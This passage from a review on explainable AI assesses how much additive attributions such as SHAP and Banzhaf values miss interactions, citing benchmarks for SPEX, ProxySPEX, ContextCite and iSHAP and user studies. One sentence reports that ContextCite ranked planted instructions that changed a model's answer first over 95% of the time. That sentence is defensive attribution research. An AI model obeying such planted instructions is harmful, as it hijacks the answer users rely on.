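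Several benchmark results would have been easier to interpret with this information. If Gosiewska and Biecek had stated the exact output they explained, we would know whether it was probabilities or log-odds, and so whether the interactions in their additive models came from the scale. Because the DeepFaith comparison has a stated sample size of ten, readers can see that it provides little evidence about KernelSHAP.

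The item on faithfulness is weaker because it requires a score but no baseline. One of Sarpong and Commey's model answers, for a credit-risk model, reports an infidelity of 0.012. That could mean that every forecast of the probability was off by 11 percentage points, or that 1.2% of forecasts were off by 100 points and the rest were exact. If the noise in the test typically moved the prediction by only 11 points, an explanation of all zeros would have scored about the same. Reporting the score of the all-zeros explanation, and the share of instances with errors above a stated size, would settle these questions with almost no extra work.

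The checklist also has no item for interaction strength, and its table of failure modes leaves out interactions. Researchers could follow all ten items without reporting how much of the model's output a sum of single-feature contributions can represent.

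## Language models and other inputs with hundreds of features

Several groups have measured how well additive functions fit text and image models, whose inputs can each have hundreds of features. They split an input into features, such as the words of a film review, the sentences of an article or the patches of a photograph. They mask a random subset of the features, run the model on the rest, record one number from its output, and repeat this thousands of times. Then they fit a linear function of indicators for which features were present to some of the records, and calculate its R² across the masks in the remaining records.

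For a classifier, the recorded number is usually the logit of a class, the model's score before it is converted to a probability. A language model that writes text has no such score, so Kang and colleagues take the model's answer to the intact input and record that answer's average log-probability per token (the negative log-perplexity) under each mask.

### Interactions as Fourier terms

Kang and colleagues describe the value function with a Fourier transform:

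v(S) = Σ F(T) × (−1)^|S ∩ T|, summed over all groups T of features.

Each group T has one coefficient, F(T), which is added to the output when S contains an even number of the group's features and subtracted when S contains an odd number. For AND, the coefficients are 0.25 for the empty group, −0.25 for each single feature and 0.25 for the pair. When both features are present, each of the four terms is 0.25, so the output is 1. When only the first is present, the terms are 0.25, 0.25, −0.25 and −0.25, so the output is 0.

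These are the terms that functional ANOVA gave for AND with balanced features. Random masks keep each feature half the time, independently of the others, so the correlations that complicated the split for tabular data don't arise here. The squared coefficients, excluding the constant, add up to the variance of the output across masks. The best additive function keeps only the constant and the single-feature terms, so its R² is the single-feature share of the variance. Apart from errors in the fit, an additive function misses only interactions on random masks. The single-feature share is 2/3 for AND and 0 for XOR, where only the constant (0.5) and the pair (−0.5) have non-zero coefficients.

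### How SPEX and ProxySPEX find the terms

A 300-word review has 2^300 coefficients, so no program can calculate them all. SPEX, short for Spectral Explainer, assumes that only a few are large and chooses its masks so that those few can be found:

1. It runs the model on structured sets of masks. The Fourier transform of each set has only 256 values, each of which is the sum of all the coefficients that fall into one "bin". If few coefficients are large, many bins contain just one of them.
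2. It repeats the runs with certain features switched, from kept to masked or the reverse. This flips the sign of F(T) if T contains an odd number of the switched features. In AND, switching the first feature flips the coefficients of the first feature and the pair, but not that of the second feature.
3. It reads the pattern of signs as a message in an error-correcting code, the kind engineers use on noisy channels, and decodes which features T contains. The settings in the paper suit groups of up to about five features.
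4. It subtracts the terms it has found from the other bins, which may leave new bins with a single large coefficient, and continues until it finds no more.

At the paper's main setting, explaining a 300-word review takes 35,328 runs of the model. *ProxySPEX* (Butler, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) needs about a tenth as many runs for equally accurate fits. It masks features at random, fits boosted trees to the model's outputs, and extracts the Fourier coefficients from the trees instead of from the model. It keeps only the largest coefficients, and about 200 were enough on the film reviews and the captioned images. If cross-validation favours it, a final regression on the recorded outputs refines the coefficients it kept.

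The extraction works upwards from the leaves of each tree. At every split, the average of the two branches gives the terms without the splitting feature, and half their difference (masked minus kept) gives the terms with it. Suppose a tree has learned AND by splitting on the first feature and then, if that is present, on the second. The lower split has leaves of 0 and 1, which give a constant of 0.5 and a coefficient of −0.5 for the second feature. The upper split combines these with the 0 on its other branch to give the four coefficients of AND. The averages are 0.25 for the constant and −0.25 for the second feature, and the half-differences are −0.25 for the first feature and 0.25 for the pair.

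Trees are well suited to finding large interactions when the subsets of those interactions also have large terms. Butler and colleagues checked whether this holds on 20 film reviews and 20 captioned images. They took the groups of features with the largest coefficients, removed one feature at a time from each group, and found that on average more than 80% of the resulting smaller groups were also among the largest. XOR lacks this hierarchy because neither feature has any effect alone, so splitting on either one first doesn't improve the fit of a tree that chooses its splits greedily. Boosted trees did poorly in a simulation with ten random five-feature interactions and no smaller terms. ProxySPEX may therefore miss interactions, but the R² of the additive fit doesn't depend on finding them.

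### How much the additive fit misses

Kang and colleagues tested 160 film reviews on DistilBERT, a small language model that another developer had trained further to classify sentiment. They also put 100 questions from each of two datasets to Llama-3.2-3B, which has three billion parameters. HotpotQA questions require facts from several Wikipedia articles, and DROP questions require counting, adding or sorting the contents of a paragraph. The features are sentences for HotpotQA and words for the other two. Each score is the average R² over 10,000 test masks per text:

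| Dataset | Features | Additive fit | SPEX | SHAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 8–15 | 0.84 | 1.00 | 0.62 |
| Film reviews | 16–31 | 0.75 | 0.97 | 0.20 |
| Film reviews | 32–63 | 0.68 | 0.93 | −0.25 |
| Film reviews | 64–127 | 0.66 | 0.87 | −1.17 |
| Film reviews | 128–255 | 0.63 | 0.82 | −3.94 |
| Film reviews | 256–511 | 0.62 | 0.76 | −6.77 |
| Film reviews | 512–1,023 | 0.61 | 0.73 | −4.78 |
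| Film reviews | 1,024–2,047 | 0.59 | 0.71 | −17.31 |
| DROP | 32–63 | 0.29 | 0.58 | −0.07 |
| DROP | 64–127 | 0.30 | 0.51 | 0.02 |
| DROP | 128–255 | 0.43 | 0.67 | 0.14 |
| DROP | 256–511 | 0.44 | 0.48 | −5.29 |
| DROP | 512–1,023 | 0.48 | 0.55 | −0.23 |
| HotpotQA | 8–15 | 0.38 | 0.87 | −1.09 |
| HotpotQA | 16–31 | 0.49 | 0.67 | 0.23 |
| HotpotQA | 32–63 | 0.45 | 0.57 | 0.13 |
| HotpotQA | 64–127 | 0.53 | 0.63 | −0.31 |

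The additive fit is a ridge regression on uniformly random masks. Its slopes estimate Banzhaf values, which are the slopes of the best additive function. A feature's Banzhaf value is its average effect over all subsets of the other features, with each subset weighted equally. LIME's score is within 0.02 of the additive fit's in every group but one.

The paper's main result is that SPEX reconstructs outputs up to about 20% better than additive methods on long inputs, but a relative gain doesn't measure how much an additive explanation misses. On reviews of 256 to 511 words, SPEX raises the R² by 23%, from 0.62 to 0.76. On the shortest DROP paragraphs it doubles the R², but only to 0.58, which is below the additive fit's 0.62 on those reviews. The additive fits' own R² values are more informative because they show the share of variance due to interactions, which is about 40% on reviews of 128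 words or more and 47% to 71% in the question-answering groups.

On the longest reviews, these interactions account for 41% of the variance, and SPEX recovers 12 of those 41 percentage points. On short inputs, where a regression can include every pair, adding only pairs often recovers most of the variance that single features miss. On reviews of 32 to 63 words, it raises the R² from 0.68 to 0.90. Larger groups also matter on the shortest HotpotQA texts, where the R² is 0.38 with single sentences, 0.63 with pairs, 0.77 with triples and 0.84 with groups of four.

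If an average R² below 0.5 counts as a failure, the additive fit fails in 8 of the 17 groups, all of them question answering. Kang and colleagues report only averages, so the share of individual texts on which the fit fails could be quite different. They chose the three datasets because the tasks require models to combine features, so the figures probably overstate how much features interact in ordinary uses of language models.

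Butler and colleagues used longer inputs from the same datasets and added image captions. They compared ProxySPEX with LASSO, a linear regression that penalises the total absolute size of its coefficients and so sets many of them to zero. Each input had 1,000 test masks:

| Dataset | Inputs | Features per input |
|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 20 | 256–512 words |
| HotpotQA | 50 | 64–128 sentences |
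| DROP | 50 | 256–512 words |
| MS-COCO (captioned photographs) | 50 | 60–85 words and image patches |

Butler and colleagues varied the number of training masks from 2 to 8 times n log₂ n, where n is the number of features. For a 300-word review, this is about 4,900 to 19,700 masks. LASSO's R² levelled off as masks were added, while ProxySPEX's kept rising, with an average advantage of roughly 15% to 25%. A shortfall caused by too few samples would shrink as masks were added, so what remains must come from LASSO's additive form. The paper plots the R² values without listing them, so the table from Kang and colleagues is the better source for absolute levels.

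### Why SHAP scores below zero

SHAP's average R² is negative in 11 of the 17 groups, and on the longest reviews it is −17.31. The best additive function never scores below 0, so the additive form alone can't explain the negative scores. Kang and colleagues call the result unsurprising, because Shapley values are meant to sum to the output for the unmasked text, not to predict the outputs for masked versions.

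The Fourier terms separate the causes. Let M be the midpoint between the outputs for the empty and the full text. Then

R²(SHAP) = R²(best additive) − [ (v̄ − M)² + Σ (φᵢ/2 + F({i}))² ] / variance.

The first term in the brackets arises because a SHAP explanation must match the model's output both when all features are present and when all are masked. Its forecasts therefore average M, even if the model's outputs under random masks average something else. The second term arises because the best slope for feature i is −2F({i}), while the Shapley value also includes a share of every interaction that involves i and an odd number of features in total.

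SHAP can score very poorly even when a model is almost additive on random masks. Suppose the model's output is the share of ten features that are present, plus a bonus of 1 if all ten are. The best additive function has an R² of 0.96, because only one mask in 1,024 gets the bonus. The Shapley values divide the bonus equally among the features, which doubles every slope from 0.1 to 0.2, and the R² falls to −9.2. However, for the full input, which is the one the user wanted explained, the best additive function returns 1.01, about half the model's output of 2.

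This also suggests why SHAP's score tends to fall as reviews get longer. If a review has 300 words that contribute equally, the outputs for the empty and full text differ by about 35 times the standard deviation of the output across random masks. If the average output under masking is off the midpoint between those two outputs by 8% of the distance between them, R² drops by more than 7, enough to explain the −6.77.

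Sampling error probably adds to the problem on long texts, where KernelSHAP has to estimate hundreds of values. It can't explain much of the average R² of −1.09 on the shortest HotpotQA texts, because with up to 14 sentences there are more training masks than possible subsets. A few texts with very low R² could explain that average, because R² has no lower limit and one extreme value can dominate an average.

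### ContextCite's more favourable results

Linear fits look much better in work on context attribution, the task of finding which sentences in a supplied text led a language model to write a particular statement. In *ContextCite*, Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues (2024) repeatedly deleted a random half of the sentences, recorded the logit of the statement's probability, and fitted a LASSO. They evaluated the method with Llama-3-8B and Phi-3-mini on up to 1,000 examples from each of HotpotQA, TyDi QA and a set of news articles to summarise. In TyDi QA, the context is a whole Wikipedia article, with 166 sentences on average.

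ContextCite matched or beat attention weights, gradients, text similarity and leave-one-out scores with only 32 masked versions of the context. So few versions can be enough because a statement often depends on a handful of sentences. In one example, two of 98 sentences mattered, and removing both lowered the logit by nearly the sum of their separate effects.

Cohen-Wang and colleagues conclude that the attributions accurately predict the effects of removing sentences, but their test is more lenient than R². They sum the attributions of the remaining sentences and compute the rank correlation between these sums and the statement's probability. Any model whose output always rises with this sum scores 1, even if the relationship is far from linear. They also don't compare the linear fit with one that includes interactions, so their results don't show how much the linear fit loses by omitting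 them. Kang and colleagues also tested HotpotQA with sentences as features, and the best additive R² they found there was 0.53.

For some purposes, an explanation only needs to rank the inputs. When Cohen-Wang and colleagues planted instructions that changed the model's answer, ContextCite ranked the planted text first more than 95% of the time. A single sentence that controls the answer has a large effect almost regardless of which other sentences are masked, so interactions hardly matter.

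Repeated information is harder for a linear fit to represent. If two sentences both state the answer, removing only one has no effect, but removing both changes the output. *AttriBoT* (2024) describes ContextCite as an approximation to leave-one-out scores, which would be zero for both sentences. ContextCite would give both a positive weight, because a random mask often removes the other one. The leave-one-out score is correct when the other sentence is present, and the ContextCite weight reflects cases where it may be missing, but neither shows that the two sentences are substitutes.

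### What the masks and the output contribute

Part of the measured interaction may come from the masking. Kang and colleagues replace each removed word with a marker for an unknown word, so a typical test input is a review with half its words blanked out. Llama probably saw few texts like that in training. ContextCite deletes whole sentences, which leaves the remaining ones readable. But deletion can create a fluent text with a new meaning, as when "never" is removed from "never fails to impress". Neither study compares replacement with deletion on the same texts, so the size of the effect is unknown.

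Random masks keep only about half the features, so the R² is also of little use for judging how well an explanation predicts the effect of changing three words of a review, which is closer to how people use explanations. *Explaining Similarity in Vision-Language Encoders with Weighted Banzhaf Interactions* (2025) makes the masking rate adjustable by keeping each feature with probability p. Scores at both p = 0.5 and p = 0.9 would show whether additive explanations fit better near the original input.

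How strongly features interact depends on the scale of the output a study records. In the earlier example, the model starts with log-odds of −4 and each of two features adds 3. The best additive function has an R² of 1 for the logit, 0.93 for the log-probability and 0.92 for the probability. The log-probability flattens out as the model becomes certain, since it can't rise above 0. Cohen-Wang and colleagues chose logits because probabilities are bounded, and *Learning to Attribute with Attention* (2025) follows them in using logits for attributions to single tokens.

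Kang and colleagues used logits for the film reviews and log-perplexity for the questions. This difference could partly explain the lower additive scores on the questions, along with the harder tasks and the different model. But the choice of scale doesn't explain the poor fit on the reviews, where the additive fit misses about 40% of the variance even in logits. Perplexity without the logarithm would be a worse target for a linear fit, because it grows exponentially as the answer becomes less likely. Butler and colleagues write "perplexity" in their main text and "log-perplexity" in the appendix.

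### Images and captions

CLIP scores how well a caption fits an image. When an explanation of that score gives each feature a single value, a high value for a patch in a picture of a dog and a ball doesn't show which word of the caption the patch supports. *Explaining Similarity in Vision-Language Encoders with Weighted Banzhaf Interactions* tested this with a pointing game on 500 inputs. Single-feature methods such as Banzhaf values failed to tell several objects in an image apart, while methods with pairwise terms succeeded.

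*Proxy-Based Approximation of Shapley and Banzhaf Interactions* (Thies, Baniecki and colleagues, May 2026) presents ProxySHAP, a more accurate way to estimate such interactions. Like ProxySPEX, it fits boosted trees to the model's outputs, but it calculates the interactions directly from the trees' leaves, without a Fourier transform. This was usually faster, sometimes by a factor of 10,000 or more for deep trees. ProxySHAP can also use the differences between the trees' predictions and the model's outputs to estimate interactions that the trees missed. This correction helps mainly with fewer than 30 features and can make the estimates worse with more.

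Across 54 datasets, ProxySHAP had lower errors than ProxySPEX, often by orders of magnitude. Most of these tests compare estimated interactions with exact ones, so they don't measure how well an additive function predicts the model's output. For CLIP, Thies and colleagues report an R², but it divides the squared error by the sum of the squared outputs instead of by their variation around the average. Their figures therefore aren't comparable with those of Kang and colleagues. If the outputs average 10 with a standard deviation of 1, always guessing 10 scores 0.99 on Thies and colleagues' measure and 0 on Kang and colleagues'.

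### Which models these tests cover

The R² tests cover small models. DistilBERT has about 66 million parameters, and the version of CLIP that Butler and colleagues tested has about 150 million. For HotpotQA and DROP, they list Llama models with 8 billion parameters in their main text, but their appendix describes the 3-billion-parameter model that Kang and colleagues used. Thies and colleagues tested two versions of CLIP, and in their only language task, DistilBERT classifies film reviews with 14 features. Cohen-Wang and colleagues tested larger models, up to Llama-3-70B, but measured rank correlations and drops in log-probability instead of R².

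Kang and colleagues also explained GPT-4o mini's answers to a single prompt, a version of the trolley problem in which the trolley is heading away from the people. The model answered wrongly 92.1% of the time. SHAP attributed the errors to both occurrences of "trolley". SPEX found a negative interaction among those two occurrences and the words "pulling" and "lever", which is consistent with the model answering the familiar version of the puzzle. On the same prompt, Llama-3.2-3B was right 11.8% of the time. Deleting the last sentence, a seemingly harmless remark about not having stretched, raised this to 20.8%. SHAP had given negative values to words such as "pulling" and "lever" and positive values to the words around them, which left it unclear whether the sentence as a whole helped or hurt.

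All of these language models are far behind the leading ones of late 2026, and the results can't safely be extrapolated to those. Applying the method to the leading models would be expensive, because each explained text takes thousands of runs. The method also needs the probability of a fixed answer, which some providers don't reveal. If a model reasons at length before it answers, researchers would also have to decide whether to keep that reasoning fixed while they mask the input or have the model rewrite it each time.

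## What changes when explanations show interactions

Showing interactions is the natural remedy if single-feature numbers can mislead by hiding them. SPEX and ProxySPEX do this for long texts. Tables usually have fewer features, so calculating a term for every pair is often practical. But each extra term gives people another number to read, and an explanation that fits the model more closely helps only those who can use it.

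### Pairs, groups and regions

SHAP interaction values extend SHAP to pairs of features. For features i and j, they average the interaction over all sets T of other features that the instance might keep:

Φᵢⱼ = Σ [ |T|! (d − |T| − 2)! / (d − 1)! ] × [ v(T ∪ {i, j}) − v(T ∪ {i}) − v(T ∪ {j}) + v(T) ].

The interactions are the pair terms of the n-Shapley values for n = 2, and the main effects are the single-feature terms. Ten features give 10 main effects and 45 pair terms. *How do features act in an individual prediction?* (2026) notes that these values can be calculated exactly for tree ensembles.

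*Faith-Shap* (Tsai, Yeh and Ravikumar, 2022) instead defines its terms by how well they fit v(S). The user chooses the largest group size to include, and the method finds the terms whose sums come closest to v(S) over all subsets S. It uses the weights that produce ordinary Shapley values when the largest size is 1. *TT-FSI* (2026) notes that the fit is exact if no larger group interacts. SHAP interaction values are also exact when features interact only in pairs.

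The two methods differ when larger groups interact. For the logical AND of four features, with baseline (0,0,0,0) and instance (1,1,1,1), the scores work out as follows:

| Explanation | Terms | R² over masks |
|---|---|---|
| Shapley values | 4 | −3.27 |
| SHAP interaction values | 10 | 0.29 |
| Faith-Shap, up to pairs | 10 | 0.38 |
| Faith-Shap, up to triples | 14 | 0.91 |

With one feature missing, the Shapley values predict 0.75, but the model returns 0. Adding pairwise interactions removes most of that error, but reaching an R² above 0.9 requires 14 of the 15 possible terms. The terms can also be confusing. When pairs are included, Faith-Shap gives every feature a value of −0.2, although no feature ever lowers the output.

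Xu, Cüppers and Vreeken (2024), in *Succinct Interaction-Aware Explanations*, keep the list short by putting each feature in exactly one group. Their method, iSHAP, first tests every pair for an average interaction that differs from zero. Using only groups whose members are linked through such pairs, it looks for the grouping that minimises

(f(x) − Σ v(G))² + λ × (number of pairs inside groups),

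where the sum runs over the groups G, v is shifted so that v(no features) = 0, and λ sets the penalty for each pair. It then calculates Shapley values with whole groups as the players.

The first part of this formula depends only on the total for the full instance, so it can miss interactions that cancel. For example, with baseline 0, the model x₁x₂ − x₃x₄ predicts 0 at (1,1,1,1), and each feature alone also gives 0, so the best grouping is four separate features. iSHAP then returns the ordinary Shapley values of 0.5, 0.5, −0.5 and −0.5, which show neither interaction.

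Regional explanations are still additive, but each refers to only part of the data. *Decomposing Global Feature Effects Based on Feature Interactions* (Herbinger, Wright and colleagues, 2023) introduced GADGET, which divides the data into regions with a decision tree. The splits are chosen to make each feature's effect as similar as possible across the instances within a region. In a bike-rental model, for example, the hour of the day has one effect on working days and another on days off, so a split on working day separates the two patterns. *GRANITE* (2026) extends regional explanations to a wider family of attribution methods by drawing replacement values only from within the region.

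XOR shows how much a split can help. With 0 and 1 equally likely as replacements, its Shapley values at (1,1) were −0.25 each, with an R² over masks of 0.33. Within the region where the first feature is 1, the model returns 1 minus the second feature, so the attributions become 0 and −0.5, and the R² rises to 1. The explanation then consists of two numbers and one rule, "the first feature is 1". But the first feature gets 0 only because every instance in the region shares its value, and a reader who overlooks the rule could conclude that the feature has no effect.

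### Gains on real tables

To test iSHAP on real data, Xu and colleagues built new data points by taking each feature at random from one of two instances. They added up the matching contributions from the two explanations and compared the total with the model's output. On a credit dataset, iSHAP reached an R² of 0.9, compared with 0.6 to 0.7 for SHAP, LIME and n-Shapley values. On two datasets with few features, all four methods did well.

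The n-Shapley explanations had a term for every subset of features, so having more terms did not guarantee better forecasts. One possible reason is that an interaction between a value from one instance and a value from the other appears in neither explanation. iSHAP's lead also depends on how the test treats groups. If a new point always takes a whole group from the same instance, the test never breaks up the interactions iSHAP found, which would make the test easier for iSHAP than for SHAP.

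Xu and colleagues also explained a random forest's prediction that a 55-year-old Covid-19 patient with hypertension and diabetes would survive. SHAP gave nine numbers, including +7.1 percentage points for hypertension, which made this known risk factor look protective. iSHAP gave six numbers, including 28.8 points for age, hypertension and diabetes as a group, of which 18.6 came from their interaction. Xu and colleagues interpret this to mean that the two diseases reduce the predicted odds of survival less at 55 than in the mostly much older patients in the data. The grouped explanation no longer makes hypertension look protective, but it doesn't show whether the forest would have predicted better or worse odds for this patient without hypertension. For n-Shapley values, the paper reports 2,516 terms, although nine features can form only 511 groups, which would still be far too many to read.

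Evidence on how often interactions are worth including comes from explanations of whole models. In *Considerations When Learning Additive Explanations for Black-Box Models*, Tan, Hooker and colleagues (2018) trained a neural network on each of five datasets, then trained simpler models to imitate it. One was a sum of single-feature curves, another also included terms for pairs of features, and a third was a decision tree, which can represent interactions of any order. The score for the first two datasets is root mean squared error, where lower is better. For the other three it is AUC, which measures how well a classifier ranks cases, and higher is better.

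| Dataset | Neural network | Curves | Curves and pairs | Decision tree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bikeshare (error) | 0.38 | 0.98 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Loan (error) | 1.91 | 2.35 | 2.13 | 2.66 |
| Magic (AUC) | 94.06 | 90.75 | 90.75 | 91.44 |
| Pneumonia (AUC) | 82.18 | 82.24 | 82.23 | 79.38 |
| FICO (AUC) | 79.37 | 79.42 | 79.44 | 78.19 |

Adding pairwise interactions helped a lot on Bikeshare, somewhat on Loan and hardly at all on the other three datasets. The tree scored better than the curves on two datasets and worse on three. These scores compare each explanation with the true outcomes instead of the network's predictions, so they are only indirect evidence of faithfulness. On Pneumonia and FICO, the curves scored slightly better than the network they explain.

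By the same measure, individual SHAP explanations look nearly perfect. Their error on Bikeshare was 0.37, about the same as the network's own, because the SHAP values for each prediction add up to that prediction by design.

### Fifty readers of whole-model explanations

Tan and colleagues then tested which explanations people could use. Their 50 participants were doctoral students in science and engineering or graduates who had taken a machine-learning course. Each saw one explanation of the Bikeshare network and answered questions about it. Twenty-four people saw either curves or a tree with five features, and 14 saw a two-feature version of one of these. The last 12 saw either a linear equation with two features or a set of rules. These are the results for all but the rules:

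| | Curves, 5 features | Tree, 5 features | Curves, 2 features | Tree, 2 features | Linear equation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ranked the top two features correctly | 75% | 58% | 100% | 86% | 83% |
| Calculated the effect of a temperature change | 33% | 25% | 14% | 100% | 83% |
| Found an error in the data | 33% | 8% | – | – | – |
| Average minutes taken | 11.7 | 17.5 | 7.2 | 6.2 | 5.2 |
| Error of the explanation | 1.07 | 1.16 | 1.14 | 1.30 | 1.54 |

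With five features, the additive curves did better on every task. Three quarters of the people shown the curves described the morning and late-afternoon peaks in demand, while none of those shown the tree did. Some differences are tiny, though. Each group had about 12 people, so 33% against 25% on the temperature question is a difference of one person.

Tan and colleagues conclude that practitioners made better use of additive explanations, even though non-additive ones tend to be more accurate. But the non-additive explanation in this comparison was a tree that was less accurate than the additive curves. A deeper tree, with an error of 1.00, nearly matched the full set of curves, but it had 64 leaves and was too large to read on a page. The study therefore shows that people made better use of readable curves than of a readable tree. It doesn't show how they would have done with curves plus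 pairwise interactions, which had a much lower error than curves alone.

The temperature question, the closest to a forecast, asked how predicted demand changes at 11 o'clock when the temperature rises from 15 to 20. All seven readers of the small tree got it right, compared with one of the seven who saw two curves. Interactions probably don't explain the difference, because 83% of readers of the linear equation, which is additive, also got it right. The tree and the equation both give exact numbers, while readers of a curve have to estimate them from a plot.

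Readers could understand an explanation and still come away with a false belief about the model. Everyone who saw the linear equation said that demand rises with the hour, as the equation implies, but the network had learned a pattern with two daily peaks.

### Do readers treat attributions as forecasts?

Kleinau, Preim and Meuschke (2025) built *FINCH*, a tool that explains single predictions by introducing interactions one feature at a time. It might begin with a curve of bike rentals by hour, then show the curve for weekends, then for winter weekends. Each curve averages the model's predictions for real instances that resemble the one being explained, so the tool never uses impossible combinations of feature values.

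Kleinau and colleagues tested the tool with five machine-learning experts. The experts quickly understood the curves for subsets of the data, but all five struggled with the view that separates main effects from interactions, and only three eventually felt they understood it. The experts gave the tool a usability score of 82 out of 100. No comparison group used SHAP alone, and the study didn't measure whether the tool improved anyone's forecasts. All five experts often changed feature values to see directly how a specific change affected the prediction.

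In *Explanation Navigator*, Xuan, Sokol and Hettiachchi (2026) tested what people without machine-learning training infer from an ordinary SHAP chart. The model was a neural network that scored applications for a higher credit limit from six features. In interviews, all nine participants correctly identified the largest contributions and their signs. But four also used those contributions to judge how the score would change if a feature increased. One reasoned that because three features had contributed negatively, their values were low and should go up.

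That inference can fail even for a purely additive model. In the earlier example, risk is high for the young and the old and lower in between. Age contributes positively to the risk of both a 20-year-old and a 70-year-old, but a slightly higher age would reduce the first person's risk and increase the second's. The SHAP values are exact in both cases. Because the model has no interactions, adding an interaction term to the explanation would not prevent the mistake, but plotting the prediction against age would.

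Xuan and colleagues followed the interviews with an online study of 316 people, 158 of whom saw SHAP charts. Four of the ten questions asked for something the chart shows. The other six asked about the effect of increasing a feature, what the applicant should change, or the model's behaviour in general, and the correct answer to each was "cannot tell from this explanation". Some participants first used a chatbot that pointed out what the chart could not answer, and others used a version that also supplied a suitable explanation. Neither chatbot was available during the test.

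| Preparation | Correct when the chart has the answer | Correct when it doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| Chart and a short note | 67.6% | 28.7% |
| Chatbot that explains the chart's limits | 79.2% | 49.7% |
| Chatbot that also supplies another explanation | 80.4% | 65.7% |

Participants' scores on the answerable questions rose with the chatbots, which suggests that the chatbots did more than make people cautious. Choosing "cannot tell" more often would, by itself, have lowered those scores.

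In the interviews, adding more explanations without discussing their limits did not reliably correct people's misunderstandings. Participants saw SHAP values next to a chart of how the score responds to each feature, yet several kept relying on whichever explanation they found most intuitive. Some treated agreement between the charts as proof that they had read the first one correctly. An extra panel of interaction terms might also fail to correct misunderstandings, although Xuan and colleagues didn't test one.

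Someone who answers "higher" when the chart can't determine the answer has made an unsupported inference, but the score might still go up, so the 28.7% is not the share of people with correct beliefs about the model. Counting false beliefs requires comparing the answers with the model's output after the change.

*Quality Without Usefulness* (2026) gave a judge, probably a language model and not a person, SHAP values for a forecasting model. The judge had to predict whether changing the three most influential features would make the output higher, lower or similar, and was right in 53.3% of 120 cases. The three outcomes were not equally common, and always answering "higher" would have been right about 47% of the time, so the SHAP values were not much help. The paper uses a lower baseline, the 33.3% chance rate. Adding a written explanation raised the score to 57.9%, a difference that could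 easily be due to chance.

### When a poor fit misleads someone

A benchmark measures the mismatch between an explanation and a model, but a person is misled only if they infer something false from the explanation, which depends on what they want to know. Patel, Strobel and Zick (2020), in *High Dimensional Model Explanations*, describe a loan applicant with a low income and high debts, either of which may be enough for a rejection. If 1 stands for rejection, this is the logical OR from earlier, where each feature has a Shapley value of 0.5 and the R² over masks is 1/3.

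An applicant can correctly conclude from these values that both income and debt counted against them, but would be wrong to conclude that paying off the debts would halve the problem, because the model would still reject them on income alone. The explanation and its benchmark score are the same whichever conclusion the applicant draws. An explanation that showed main effects of 1 and 1 and an interaction term of −1 would give the applicant enough information to work out the effect of paying off the debts, provided they knew how to add the terms.

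None of these user studies tested whether people can do that. A direct test would give one group the SHAP values for a prediction and another group the same values split into main effects and interactions. Both groups would answer a question like Tan and colleagues' about temperature, and the researchers would check the answers against the model's output.
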